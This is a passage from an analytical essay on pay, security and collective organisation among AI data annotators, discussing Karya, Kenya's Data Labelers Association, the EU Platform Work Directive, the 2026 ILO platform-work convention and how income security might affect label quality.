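| Higher pay | More money for each hour worked | No, though savings can do a similar job |
| Secure employment | Notice, regular hours and access to employees' benefits | The benefits are, but the job is not |
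| Collective bargaining | Influence over pay, time limits and guidelines | No, though a union can win benefits |
| Ownership of the data | A payment if someone buys the data again | No, because it depends on finding a buyer |
| Income without work | Something to live on when projects stop | Yes |

The reforms can reinforce one another. Esping-Andersen argued that workers with other means of support find it easier to act together, because they risk less by striking or complaining. A union may in turn campaign for better benefits.

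### Karya's wages and royalties

Karya, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru, pays people in India, many of them in villages, to record speech and to translate or label text in Indian languages. In 2023 it advertised pay of at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and promised workers royalties whenever it resold their data. Time magazine reported that year that Karya had paid about $800,000 to some 30,000 people. That averages $27 each, or a little over five hours' work at $5 an hour, so for most workers Karya's pay could only supplement other income.

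Royalties suit speech recordings better than preference labels, because a recording of someone reading in Marathi can remain useful for years, while developers want comparisons of answers from their current model. Developers may also insist on keeping those comparisons to themselves, which would prevent a second sale.

In a 2020 study, a team that included two of Karya's future founders collected 109 hours of Marathi speech from 36 people. The recordings from low-income participants were about as good as those from university students, which is evidence against the assumption some buyers might make that poor people do poor work. But the study did not compare different levels of pay or security, and a recording is easier to check than a preference because it can be compared with the sentence the speaker was asked to read.

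### If annotators owned the vendor

A worker-owned annotation cooperative would go further, though the idea is still mostly a proposal. Its members would own the vendor, choose its managers, and decide together how long a comparison should take. They would also keep the vendor's margin. Sacra's estimate implies that Mercor keeps $39 to $60 for each hour that earns a contractor $90. Much of this goes on recruitment, checking and sales, however, which a cooperative would also have to pay for.

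Members could use part of the margin to support one another between projects. Suppose the cooperative saved $10 for every hour worked. A member who worked 20 hours a week for six weeks would build up $1,200, enough to cover about nine days of expenses for a household that needs $4,000 a month. The fund would also be fragile, because members would all depend on the same few developers, and many would need help at once when one developer stopped buying. A state scheme spreads that risk across the whole economy.

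The case for owning the data itself rests partly on bargaining power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. They want journalists, researchers and other producers to negotiate together over how AI companies may use their work. They did not write the proposal with annotators in mind, but a cooperative could bargain in the same way over new labels, which the developer cannot copy from elsewhere.

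Vincent and colleagues also argue that people provide better data when they have "a stake in the gains". They offer no measurement, and a shared stake can be a weak incentive. If 1,000 members divide the proceeds equally, a member whose careful work adds $100 to a dataset's value receives an extra ten cents. Members might still take care out of pride or loyalty rather than for the money.

Better evidence supports giving workers a say in task design. In a 2017 field experiment, the Stanford-led team behind Daemo, a crowdsourcing marketplace meant to govern itself, had workers try out draft tasks and comment on them. Tasks that the buyers then revised produced better results than the original versions. The method does not depend on worker ownership, so any vendor could use it. GlobalLogic, by contrast, discouraged its content moderators from asking one another too many questions.

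### Kenya's Data Labelers Association

Annotators in Kenya have organised without owning the vendor or having a contract to bargain over. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the Data Labelers Association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements for workers who often earn a few dollars a day. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornography for eight hours a day before starting a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

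If the demand about non-disclosure agreements were met, annotators would be free to describe their past work. Vendors could then identify experienced annotators more easily, which could affect the quality of labels as well as annotators' livelihoods.

So far the association's main instruments are voluntary. *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (2025), by its president, Joan Kinyua, reports that she helped to draw up Kenya's first model contract for AI data workers and a voluntary code of conduct for employers. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that the association is working with the Ministry of Labour on a code for employers, as a first step towards legislation. There is no public count of how many vendors have adopted a voluntary code or changed what they pay, and no one has published a comparison of labels from vendors that follow the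 code and vendors that don't.

The association's leaders acknowledge their weak position. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, one says employers have little reason to pay more because they "already have someone in the pipeline" when a frustrated worker leaves. Marx called such people the industrial reserve army. Qin and Cheon explain that the unemployed and underemployed compete for scarce jobs, which lowers wages and weakens the bargaining position of those who have work. Unlike a model contract, unemployment benefit would ease that pressure.

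### The EU Platform Work Directive

Voluntary codes leave the decision to employers, but the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to change their laws. The directive applies to platforms that organise work done in the EU, online or in person, wherever the platform is based. It may therefore cover a German developer's annotators in Berlin, but it does not cover those in Nairobi.

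Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe the main changes in the EU's platform work law. The law is to presume that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing those systems, and give workers a private channel to talk and organise. Such a channel would have been useful to GlobalLogic's raters in the United States, whose employer restricted workplace chat after a colleague circulated a pay survey.

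An annotator whom a court reclassifies as an employee gains a minimum wage and whatever sickness and unemployment benefits employees have in that country. Because the directive sets no benefits of its own, it can lead to decommodification only where national benefits are good and the annotator can qualify for them.

Its rules on automated decisions bear more directly on prediction 4, that annotators who can't afford to lose work give the expected answer. Platform drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings. An annotator who fears a low score may similarly accept a doubtful guideline. A right to contest the score lowers that risk if the person hearing the appeal understands the subject. The problem for Outlier's business expert was that the human reviewer lacked expertise.

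Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all the others missed it, and that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing protections. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December. The directive has therefore not yet changed annotators' contracts in most of the EU, and it is far too early for evidence of its effect on labels in the countries that acted in time.

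### The International Labour Organization's convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted its first convention on platform work in Geneva on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The ILO is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. The convention reaches beyond Europe and covers both employees and the self-employed. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) names data labelling among the online tasks the convention covers.

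The convention offers less on social security than that breadth suggests. Under Article 12, platform workers must have access on terms no worse than those of other workers "with the same classification of status in employment". A self-employed annotator is therefore entitled to the same treatment as self-employed plumbers and translators. If they have no sickness benefit, Article 12 does not require one for the annotator. De Stefano, a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, accepts in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that this may leave gaps, though countries remain free to do better.

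Pay follows the same pattern. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to ensure that employees on platforms receive at least any applicable minimum wage, but only to consider doing the same for the self-employed.

The convention does more to address opaque decisions. When an automated system makes a significant decision that harms someone's access to work, the platform must explain it in writing on request. Most respondents to the American union survey found the standards for keeping their work unclear, so an explanation could spare them some guessing. But an annotator who learns that the system ranks people by speed and agreement would also know how to keep the job without reading closely.

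Under the convention, online work should "preferably" be governed by the law of the country where it is done. De Stefano warns that a platform may instead use its standard terms to send disputes to a distant court, and few annotators would pursue a small unpaid sum abroad. He argues that the convention's guarantee of easy access to a remedy should prevent this, but national courts will have to decide whether it does.

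The convention also binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. Unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify in September 2026, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The convention has therefore had no legal effect on annotators' work, so no one can yet test whether such an effect changes the quality of their labels.

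### If the work moves

Annotators need little more than a laptop and an internet connection, so a vendor facing higher costs in one country can recruit in another. The people a reform was meant to protect might then lose their work.

The risk that a vendor will move work elsewhere depends partly on who pays for the reform. Reclassifying contractors as employees raises the vendor's cost per label. A tax-funded pension or sickness benefit doesn't raise it directly, although annotators who have one can hold out for better pay. Some work is also hard to move, because few people outside Denmark speak Danish and few lawyers outside California know its tenancy law. General comparisons in English are much easier to move, and the annotators who do them already have the least bargaining power.

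A common minimum in many countries would reduce the advantage of moving work elsewhere, which is one argument for the ILO convention, but it would not stop developers from replacing annotators with an AI judge. When an AI judgement costs a fraction of a cent, even a modest increase in the cost of human annotation could persuade a developer to switch, unless the developer needs to know what people think.

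### Secure people can be careless too

A guaranteed income might make annotators less careful, because long answers would be just as tedious to read but losing the work would matter less. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz formalized this worry in 1984, in a model where the fear of unemployment keeps workers from slacking. Suppose an annotator earns $20 an hour, finds careful reading a burden worth $2 an hour, and has a one-in-four chance of losing the work if careless. If the annotator would have only $5 an hour without the work, the expected loss from carelessness is $3.75, which is more than the $2 burden, so it's better to read carefully. If benefits raise that $5 to $14, the expected loss drops to $1.50, and it's better to skim.

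The vendor could restore the incentive by catching one careless annotator in three, or by raising pay to $22. Either would make careful labels more expensive, as in the bonus model, where care cost more when annotators had better alternatives.

But fear of losing work also discourages annotators from disagreeing. Suppose the same annotator would give up $2 an hour to avoid approving an answer she thinks is wrong, and she has a one-in-four chance of losing the work if she disagrees with the reviewer. With a fallback of $5 she approves the answer, and with $14 she objects. In this example, security makes her more candid but less careful, so its effect on the labels depends on whether false agreement or carelessness does more damage.

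*Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, a field experiment by Supreet Kaur and colleagues, suggests that worry affects attention, contrary to another of the model's assumptions. The researchers studied low-income workers in India who made disposable leaf plates for piece rates, and randomly chose some to receive part of their wages early. Those who received the money early paid off debts, then produced more and made fewer mistakes. They had already earned the money, so the improvement did not come from a higher rate.

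The experiment gives the best reason to expect some improvement in annotators' attention, especially among the poorest. However, its workers made plates, which is a different task from judging chatbot answers, and an early payment offers much less security than a steady income. A vendor worried about the loss of discipline could keep paying a bonus for accuracy on golden questions. This would still reward careful reading, but the annotator's next month of work would not depend on it.
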